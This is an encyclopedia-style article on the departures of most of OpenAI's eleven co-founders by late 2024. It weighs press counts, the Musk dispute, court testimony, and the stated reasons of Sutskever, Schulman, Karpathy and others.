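# The departure of most of OpenAI's co-founders by late 2024

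## The eleven founders and how the press counted them

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founding announcement named eleven people. By the autumn of 2024 only three were still there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Wojciech Zaremba, a researcher. Three of the other eight had left since February.

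OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. Some of its staff work on alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, the co-founders who left in May and August 2024, were both leading alignment work at the time. That is a large part of why outsiders read the shrinking number of founders as a sign of how the company treats safety.

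OpenAI's founders promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the company later added a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, described plans to end the nonprofit's control while raising capital at a reported valuation of $150 billion. The company completed its conversion in October 2025, and the nonprofit continues as the OpenAI Foundation.

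In November 2023, between the creation of the subsidiary and the conversion, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former directors have since testified that they removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Brockman quit in protest and returned with Altman. Sutskever, one of the directors behind the dismissal, lost his board seat but stayed on as an employee for another six months.

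### The list of December 2015

The figure of eleven comes from a single paragraph in the announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December 2015, with Brockman and Sutskever as the named authors. They introduced Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, as research director, and Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer. They then listed seven "other founding members": the researchers Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, the roboticist Trevor Blackwell, and the engineers Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata. Five outside advisers came next, followed by the two co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla.

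OpenAI's founding announcement does not use the word "co-founder". Reporters later applied it to eleven people, the nine staff and two co-chairs, and by that count three of the eleven remained in the autumn of 2024. The count excludes advisers, such as the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and donors, such as Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. A stricter count would include only the nine staff described in the announcement as founding members. Two of them, Brockman and Zaremba, remained, a similar proportion.

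A tally counts everyone on the list equally, though their ties to OpenAI differed widely. At the founding, Altman was still president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and he became OpenAI's full-time chief executive only in 2019. Musk was a co-chair and a donor, and his leaving the board in 2018 is counted as his departure. Zaremba had not yet finished his doctorate at New York University. Cheung later recalled that at the start "it was just me and Greg Brockman working in his apartment". Vagata had moved to Stripe by the end of 2016.

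The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reprinted the announcement as a press release, *Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), with the same eleven names. In the reprint, Brockman and Sutskever want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's own site the sentence ends with "as possible" and omits "safely".

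### Four, three or two

Six of the eleven founders, including Musk and Karpathy, had left by the end of 2018, and the other five stayed for the next four years. Karpathy's return in 2023 brought the number at the company to six. He left again in February 2024 and Sutskever followed in May, so only Altman, Brockman, Schulman and Zaremba remained. In July 2024 the Observer ran an article headlined *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024).

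That count was out of date within weeks. On Monday 5 August, Schulman announced on X that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company. A few hours later, Brockman posted that he was taking a sabbatical for the rest of 2024, his first real rest, he wrote, since helping to start OpenAI nine years earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) listed three remaining founders, Altman, Brockman and Zaremba. The technology site TechCrunch also reported three, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) repeated that figure in Fortune's *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*.

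Other reporters counted two remaining founders from the same two announcements. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic* reported that "with the absence of" Brockman and Schulman, Altman and Zaremba were the two left. The Financial Times seems to have counted the same way, though the evidence is second-hand. A forum user, CosmicTaco, wrote in *Where Have OpenAI’s Founders Gone?* that the newspaper's article found two founders still "active", and listed Brockman with the year's leavers. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that more than 80 percent of the founding team no longer worked at OpenAI. That also implies two remained, since nine of eleven is 82 percent and eight of eleven is 73.

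Business Insider also gave the number two, but for a different pair of people than the South China Morning Post's article. The headline of Business Insider's *The core crew that helped Sam Altman start OpenAI has dwindled* (2024) continued "from 10 to 2", while the article itself reported that eight of the eleven founders had left and three remained, including Brockman. The figures are consistent because the headline counts only the people who helped Altman. Excluding Altman himself leaves ten founders at the start and two, Brockman and Zaremba, at the end.

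The counts differed mainly because some covered founders who were "employed" at OpenAI and others those who were "active", not because the facts were in dispute. Clark wrote in *The AI Founder Exodus* that three founding members were "still employed" there. Three is the better figure for the autumn of 2024 because Brockman kept his title, had given a date for the end of his leave, and did come back.

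### Why Murati's exit revived the tally

On Wednesday 25 September 2024 Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced on X that she was leaving after six and a half years. She had joined in 2018, more than two years after OpenAI was announced, and was not one of the eleven founders. Her departure did not change the number of co-founders remaining, which had last fallen when Schulman left seven weeks earlier. But Hetzner's report on her resignation the next morning also stated that three of the eleven remained, and noted that one of the three was on sabbatical.

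Fortune (2024) illustrated a second article on the resignations with a March 2023 picture of the company's four senior executives: Murati, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Eighteen months later, Altman was the only one of the four at work. Murati had run much of the company day to day, so her departure mattered more to the question of who was left at the top than that of most people on the 2015 list. She also left while OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit business, which gave investors a new reason to ask that question. The founder count was readily available for stories about the company's leadership, and reporters used it.

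A few hours after her post, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president who ran a research team, also announced their resignations, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*. Altman told staff that the three decisions were amicable and uncoordinated. He said he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt", and added that OpenAI was "not a normal company".

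When she left, Murati said publicly that she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She later founded an AI startup, Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph joined her there, but Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January 2026 that he and two other members of its founding team were returning to OpenAI.

Press accounts compiled by Fortune described a more strained relationship between her and Altman. According to these accounts, she wrote him a private memo before the board crisis questioning his management and shared her concerns with the directors, who relied on them in part when they dismissed him. On 6 May 2026, the federal court in Oakland, California, heard her recorded testimony about that period. The testimony was part of Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

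Murati said that her concern had been Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always". According to Futurism, she answered "yes" when the lawyers asked whether he had undermined her as technology chief and whether he had set executives against one another. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported her saying that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model, by misstating the legal view on whether it had to go before an internal safety board.

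(Bloomberg's reporters gave the "creating chaos" remark as a description of Musk. That is probably a slip. Musk left the board in 2018, the year Murati arrived, and her other answers on the subject are about Altman.)

But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, because she feared that the company would fall apart. This does not contradict the story of the memo, since someone can complain to a board about her boss without wanting him dismissed. Her answers make distrust of Altman a plausible part of why she left, but she did not give it as her reason at the time. The lawyers asked her about the events of 2023, not her resignation in 2024, and she stayed for ten months after the board crisis ended.

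### What became of the three

Brockman returned to work in November 2024, some weeks before his leave was due to end, so any count that had treated him as departed had to be revised. When Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications, stepped back for health reasons in April 2026, Brockman took over the product organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Simo left for good in July, and PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that he was overseeing the ChatGPT business. By late August Altman was still chief executive but Brockman was running the company from day to day, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who drew on reporting by The Verge.

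One episode from that summer bears on every departure discussed here, because it shows that farewell posts from OpenAI are evidence of what the leaver was willing to say in public, and sometimes of little else. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer but not a founder, wrote on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave" to pursue other opportunities, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). Three months later, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* gave a different account, in which Brockman had telephoned her in August to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end.

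Zaremba's case is harder to classify. On 24 March 2026, Taylor (2026), who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba was joining the foundation as Head of AI Resilience. The job is to fund work that helps society cope with more capable AI, and Taylor listed the first areas as protection for children, defence against biological threats, and independent testing of AI models. The money comes from a $25 billion commitment that also covers research on curing diseases. Before joining the foundation, Zaremba had worked in OpenAI's laboratory for a decade, first on robotics and later on the team behind what became its reasoning models.

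Whether Zaremba has left OpenAI depends on whether the name includes its nonprofit arm, where he now works. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, correctly wrote that he had left "the frontier research world", and he no longer works for the company that builds and sells the models. But OpenAI was itself a nonprofit in 2015. Of the eleven founders, Altman and Brockman remain, and Zaremba is a third if the nonprofit arm counts. No other co-founder had left by early December 2026.

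Zaremba did not present the move as a protest. He told Heath that even if OpenAI made the safest models available, it would not solve the problem of lost jobs, and he compared AI to fire and electricity, which nobody can align. "We need to be resilient to the outcomes," he said. His exit is hard to classify as a judgment for or against the company's attention to safety, because he left the laboratory to spend the foundation's money on, among other things, the safety of AI models.

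## The founders who left early, and Karpathy's two exits

The dates of the 2024 departures are firm because the founders announced them on X and reporters covered them within hours. The Verge's *OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever is officially leaving*, for example, carried Altman's post about Sutskever's departure. The early exits are harder to date. Pamela Vagata, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Durk Kingma left with little public explanation, and the best dates for them come from career histories that journalists compiled in 2024, such as those in the Observer's *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* and Siegler's *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*.

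| Founder | Role in December 2015 | Left OpenAI | First destination | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela Vagata | Engineer | 2016 | Stripe | None found |
| Trevor Blackwell | Roboticist | 2017 | Y Combinator, where he was already a partner | None found |
| Andrej Karpathy (first exit) | Researcher | 2017 | Tesla | None found |
| Vicki Cheung | Engineer | Late 2017 or early 2018 | Lyft | None found |
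| Elon Musk | Co-chair and donor | 20 February 2018 | Tesla and SpaceX, which he already ran | To avoid a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work |
| Durk Kingma | Researcher | 2018 | Google Brain | None found |
| Andrej Karpathy (second exit) | (as above) | February 2024 | Eureka Labs, his own company | None given; he denied that any particular event was the cause |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director | 14 May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, his own company | To work on a project he called personally meaningful |
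| John Schulman | Researcher | 5 August 2024 (announced) | Anthropic | To focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Researcher | March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | To work on society's resilience to AI |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer | Still there | | |
| Sam Altman | Co-chair | Still there | | |

Of the six founders who had left by the end of 2018, Musk is the only one with a published reason for leaving, and OpenAI later gave a different one. Among those who left later, only Schulman mentioned alignment. In the post, which Fortune (2025) quoted, he added that a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

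### Four quiet departures

Vagata had the shortest stay. She came from Facebook after six years there and later led AI work at Stripe. She has since founded Pebblebed, a venture capital firm that backs young AI companies. Siegler noticed that her LinkedIn profile omits OpenAI and guessed that she was there for less than a year.

Blackwell left OpenAI after a little under eighteen months. He remained a partner at Y Combinator, which he had co-founded, until 2020.

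The two career histories give different years for the departure of Cheung, who ran OpenAI's infrastructure. Siegler writes that she left in 2017 after just over two years, while the Observer reports that she left for the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2018. Both would be roughly right if she left around the turn of the year. In 2020 she and Josh Tobin, another early OpenAI employee, co-founded Gantry, which helps companies monitor their machine-learning models.

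Kingma was the best-known researcher of the four. He co-invented the Adam optimizer, a widely used method of adjusting a neural network during training, and led the algorithms team at OpenAI. Brockman still listed him among the current staff in an email on the night of 31 January 2018. Later that year, Kingma moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories.

The same email contains the nearest thing to an explanation for these exits. "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp," Brockman wrote, using "comp" to mean pay. OpenAI (2024) published the message in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a collection of correspondence from 2015 onwards. Brockman named nobody, and he had some reason to blame a problem that money could fix, because he was writing to Musk, who had told him that afternoon that OpenAI was failing. Still, his explanation is plausible for a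 nonprofit that had about 40 staff at the start of 2017 and was recruiting against Google and Facebook, though it fits Kingma and Vagata better than Blackwell.

Nothing on record connects any of the four to a dispute about safety. They had all gone more than four years before ChatGPT appeared.

Kingma left OpenAI in 2018, before Anthropic existed, and spent the next six years at Google. On 1 October 2024, less than a week after Murati resigned, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, whose approach to AI development, he wrote, "resonates significantly with my own beliefs". Maginative, a technology site, placed the move in a pattern of "high-profile departures from OpenAI to Anthropic", although he had not come from OpenAI. His post is evidence of what he thought of Anthropic in 2024, not of why he left OpenAI in 2018. Digital Watch's *Former OpenAI leader Durk Kingma joins Anthropic*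 gives the right year for his exit but credits him with helping to develop ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E there, though both came out years after he left.

### Musk and the fight over control

Musk, who was never on OpenAI's research staff, left its board in 2018. OpenAI (2018) announced his departure on 20 February in *OpenAI supporters*, a post that mainly welcomed new donors. It mentioned no disagreement, and said that Musk would "continue to donate and advise the organization" and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict", since Tesla was becoming more focused on AI.

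Six years later, after Musk had sued, OpenAI described a struggle for power in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, posted in March 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It wrote that both sides had agreed in 2017 to create a for-profit company because AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing. Musk then wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". When the others refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and when that failed too, he left.

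The emails that OpenAI released that December largely support this. They need to be read with care because OpenAI selected them during a lawsuit and redacted parts, but they were written at the time and are better evidence than anyone's memory. In early September 2017, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. About a week later, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

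Musk also wrote that this control "will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and estimated his own influence at 25 percent if it reached sixteen. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told jurors his majority stake was meant to shrink as investors joined. The emails also support that part of his testimony.

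On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever his current intentions. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return "drive our decisions" and so had not pressed the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He would provide no more funding until they committed to staying with the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was funding their startup.

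Musk based his own account on that exchange. He testified that the "final straw" came when the others went back on what they had agreed, and that "what they really wanted to do" was create a for-profit and own as much of it as possible. The admission about financial return partly supports this account, but it is harder to reconcile with Musk's own attempt to get a majority of the same company. OpenAI says he told the others that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

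Reuters' *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that Musk, when asked about the board seat itself, gave a milder reason, saying he left to focus on SpaceX and Tesla. The 2018 announcement gave a similar reason, but an email he sent three weeks before leaving makes it look incomplete. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that unless things changed he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and "publicly reduce my association". By OpenAI's account, he told staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could raise enough money. The conflict with Tesla was therefore real, but it arose because he had failed to get either control of OpenAI or a merger, which the announcement left out.

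The other founders' testimony is less useful because Altman and Brockman were defendants. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* describes a meeting in late August 2017. Musk had recently given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, and Sutskever brought him a painting of a Tesla in return. Wired's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports Brockman's account that Musk rejected an offer of shared control, stormed round the table, picked up the painting and said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever quit. Altman testified that Musk's exit had raised the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

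Musk gave OpenAI far less than it had led people to expect. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments from all their backers, and Musk had privately promised to cover whatever the others did not provide. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he told the court. The Associated Press dated those contributions from December 2015 to May 2017, but Reuters reported him saying that he stopped funding OpenAI in 2020. He also paid the rent on its offices, which may explain the difference.

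Safety came into the quarrel mainly as a question of who should control AGI. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they wanted to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and Musk testified that he had wanted a nonprofit partly out of concern about safety. There is little sign that they argued over how carefully OpenAI was building its systems. OpenAI's lawyers said that safety had not been a priority for Musk and that he had called employees who focused on it "jackasses". Musk replied that he might have used the word. Under questioning, he also agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and that his own company, xAI, carries that risk.

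### Karpathy's two exits

Andrej Karpathy first left OpenAI partly because Musk recruited him. Early in 2017 Musk asked OpenAI for help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and Karpathy was one of four people who spent significant time on it, as OpenAI recounted in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk, who was still co-chair of the nonprofit, then hired him to run Autopilot's neural networks.

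At the trial, Musk said that Karpathy had already planned to leave. Brockman testified that Musk came to him after the hire with "an apology and a confession", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*. Both statements could be true, since Musk could have apologised for hiring someone who already planned to leave. Karpathy's own reasons for leaving in 2017 are not on record.

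Karpathy stayed somewhat involved in the argument over OpenAI's future. In January 2018, Musk sent a gloomy email forwarding a message headed "Top AI institutions today", and in his reply Brockman disputed a chart of conference papers that "Andrej sent". "Andrej" was very probably Karpathy, who was at Tesla by then.

Karpathy left Tesla in 2022, rejoined OpenAI in 2023, and resigned again in February 2024 after just under a year. The board crisis had happened three months earlier, and people speculated about why he left. He wrote on X that "nothing 'happened'" and that his leaving was "not a result of any particular event, issue or drama", and he invited people to keep the conspiracy theories coming, Business Insider reported. If we take him at his word, no single event made him leave, but his post doesn't explain why he did or show whether he was content there. He then founded Eureka Labs,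 an education company, which does not suggest a quarrel over how to build AI.

He joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder and former Tesla AI executive Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported. He works on pre-training, the large initial training runs that give Anthropic's Claude models their core knowledge and abilities. He said the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to "get back to R&D", but he did not mention safety or OpenAI.

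Karpathy's career is hard to represent in a tally of founders because whether he counted as present or departed depended on the year. He spent less than three years at OpenAI in all. If he had not come back in 2023, he would have been another early leaver, and the press would have reported two founders' exits in 2024 instead of three. With his move to Anthropic, he also became the third of the eleven to work there, after Schulman and Kingma, but only Schulman went there directly from OpenAI.

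## Why Sutskever and Schulman left

Sutskever and Schulman both left OpenAI for work they described in terms of safety, but neither said when he left that OpenAI was unsafe. Sutskever wrote that he was confident in the company, and Schulman praised its leaders for investing in alignment research. Sutskever has since given sworn evidence that makes his farewell harder to believe, though he did not name safety as his reason for leaving. There is much less evidence about Schulman's reasons, mainly two posts, the jobs he held at OpenAI and the jobs he took afterwards.

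### Two resignations in one day

When Sutskever resigned, he was OpenAI's chief scientist and led the superalignment team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI created the team in July 2023, and Leike described its plan that month in episode 24 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by mid-2027. OpenAI had committed 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured so far", which was a large promise but didn't cover computing power it acquired later.

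On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced on X that he was leaving OpenAI. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor, Jakub Pachocki. He said his next project was "very personally meaningful" to him and that he would give details later. In *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya*, Hetzner (2024) took the post to suggest that he was not leaving over safety concerns.

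Many people suspected otherwise. Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman six months earlier, publicly regretted it within days, and barely appeared in public since. "What did Ilya see?" had become a stock question online, asked by the investor Marc Andreessen among others. The question was based on the idea that Sutskever had come across some alarming technical advance. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that the dismissal might have been linked to a secret project on AI reasoning.

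Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, with a post that read "I resigned". He gave his reasons that Friday. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted his view that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they "reached a breaking point". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and was folding its work into the company's wider research. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years.

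Leike's posts are the best evidence from that week that safety had something to do with the departures. He and Sutskever led the same team, so his complaint about how OpenAI treated it also applied to Sutskever's work. But Sutskever did not make the complaint himself, and his post is close to the opposite of Leike's. They could also have left for different reasons. Leike described a long argument over priorities, while Sutskever had gone through a failed attempt to remove his boss, which would have made his position awkward however much computing power his team received.

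### Safe Superintelligence

The personally meaningful project was Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company Sutskever announced on 19 June 2024, five weeks after resigning. He founded it with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, reported that the three called safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and "our sole focus". They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They would recruit in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

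The company's name and plan are good evidence of what Sutskever wanted to work on, but weaker evidence that he thought OpenAI was building its models carelessly. The promise about product cycles can be read as a criticism of OpenAI, which had released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, in the week he left, and it resembles Leike's remark about shiny products. But the founders did not name OpenAI, and people starting a company have good reason to describe it as free of their old employer's faults.

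A week before SSI's launch, Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked with Sutskever on an image-recognition system in 2012, told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, "like Ilya Sutskever", had wanted significant resources for it, and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton knew Sutskever well but did not work at OpenAI, and he did not say whether Sutskever had told him this. His description is closer to Leike's public complaint than to anything Sutskever had said publicly by then. Hetzner wrote that Leike had also accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of 20 percent of its computing power.

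CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* put SSI's valuation at $32 billion, after it had raised more than $3 billion. In July 2026 the company gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by late August SSI had raised $7 billion and might soon unveil an AI product. Releasing a product before safe superintelligence exists would depart from the founders' original plan, under which safe superintelligence was the entire "product road map".

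### The attempt to bring him back

After Sutskever's farewell and before he started his new company, OpenAI's leaders tried to persuade him to return, according to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Brockman and Murati went to his home with letters from his colleagues. Altman also visited, and said he was disappointed that the company's reorganisation had no role for Sutskever. Sutskever seemed to be coming round to the idea of returning, but Brockman then telephoned to withdraw the offer because OpenAI could not find a suitable position for its former chief scientist.

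This account describes private conversations, so it is less reliable than a post or a transcript. If it is right, it suggests that his place in the company was a large part of the problem, and that neither side had quite decided that his departure was permanent. It also makes it less likely that he left because he thought OpenAI was dangerously careless, since he would then probably not have considered returning so soon, unless he hoped to change it from within. Nor does it fit the idea that he left because he already had a settled plan for something better.

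### What Sutskever said under oath

Sutskever gave scientific ambition as his reason for leaving OpenAI when lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned him under oath in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had left, he answered in one sentence that a new company had seemed a better place to pursue his "big new vision". He said the purpose of SSI was to do "a new and different kind of research", and when Molo pressed him on what that meant, he said he had a new idea of how to do things and wanted to try it. He did not mention safety in any of these answers, but the omission should not carry much weight, because witnesses with a lawyer beside them tend to keep their answers short.

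In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, a 52-page memo about Altman. It began with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever testified that the directors had asked him to collect the evidence after he raised the subject with them, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

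Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to calling this "planning", because removal had not been feasible until several directors left the board. He agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, as did several of its claims, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, attacked it for relying so heavily on her. Sutskever had not checked Murati's statements about the two men's earlier careers with anyone else. Asked whether he had spoken to the other employees named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" Murati, but said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". In the memo, he had suggested that the directors speak to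 certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they had. He said the whole process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

Most of the episodes Eddy went through with him concerned management. In one, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wanted to lead all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman failed to give him a firm answer. In another, Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That dispute concerned Sutskever's own job, which Pachocki later took over.

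One episode did concern safety. According to the memo, Murati said Altman had lied to her about the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and she later repeated the accusation in her own testimony. But Sutskever had not asked Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. His testimony therefore adds little to Murati's, which is the better evidence on this point.

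His answers about Anthropic also count against explaining events simply as a conflict between safety and profit. Over the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and built their company's reputation on safety, so a director who mainly wanted more cautious management might have welcomed them. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, and when Eddy asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He had once supported removing Toner from the board after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic.

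Sutskever came closer to a complaint about safety when he testified at the trial in Oakland on 11 May 2026. He said that the way Altman behaved did not serve "any grand goal", and he counted making AGI safe among such goals, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reported. His argument seems to be that people who cannot trust their chief executive, or one another, will do any difficult job badly, including making AGI safe. That is a reason to worry about safety at OpenAI, but it differs from Leike's complaint, which was about the company's priorities.

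Reuters also reported that Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. In his earlier deposition, he had said that he considered removing Altman for a year or more and then compiled a document at the directors' request. The deposition account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and comes from a transcript.

Sutskever said he changed sides during the board crisis and signed the letter calling for Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him telling the court "I simply care" and reports that he called the situation a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. Part of his testimony favored OpenAI over Musk. He said nobody had promised that the company would remain a nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyer quickly repeated the point.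 The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

All this makes the farewell post hard to take at face value. In May 2024 Sutskever declared his confidence in Altman, Brockman and Murati. Six months earlier he had written memos against Altman and Brockman, using material from Murati. He may have changed his mind, and by his own account he had learned to be warier of what Murati told him. But two years after the post he still told a court that Altman's behaviour had been bad for the effort to build safe AGI. The line about a safe and beneficial AGI was most likely a courtesy, since he had already apologised once for nearly breaking up the company and still held shares in it.

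### Schulman's note

OpenAI turned to Schulman when it lost the leaders of the superalignment team. He had led the work on training models from human feedback that produced ChatGPT, and he co-led the post-training team, which refines new models before release. The Decoder reported that he was due to take over Leike's position. SiliconANGLE reported that he was also head of alignment science and sat on the safety and security committee OpenAI set up shortly after Leike left. He resigned less than three months after Leike did.

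In the note he posted on 5 August 2024, Schulman told colleagues that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to "hands-on technical work". He had chosen Anthropic because he could "gain new perspectives" there and work with "people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He called the decision personal.

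Schulman's wish for hands-on work is believable. He was helping to run two large areas of research and had just joined a committee, and many scientists in that position would rather be doing experiments. He may also have felt short of time. The Decoder noted that about two months earlier he had said on a podcast that AGI could arrive within two or three years, and anyone who believed that had good reason to work on alignment directly.

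Schulman's denial also deserves some weight, because he did not have to include it. But he denied only a lack of support for alignment research, which means money, people and computing power for a particular kind of work. Leike had complained about safety culture and processes, which also cover how a company decides what to release and when. Both men could have been telling the truth if OpenAI's leaders funded the research generously but gave too little attention to its results.

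Leike's and Schulman's accounts are harder to reconcile on resources. According to Hetzner, Leike said that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised, while Schulman said that its leaders were very committed to investing. Timing may explain some of the difference. Leike was describing the months before May. Schulman wrote in August, after OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed over the superalignment team and had put him in charge of more of the work. He may have been treated better than Leike, or he may have described the same treatment more kindly.

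Schulman could have worked on alignment at OpenAI, with leaders who supported it, but he decided he could do it better at Anthropic, a direct rival where Leike was already working. His choice implies that he preferred the people or the research at Anthropic, and it can fairly be counted as a mild judgment against OpenAI. It does not amount to a warning about OpenAI's models, and Schulman gave none.

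### From Anthropic to Murati's startup

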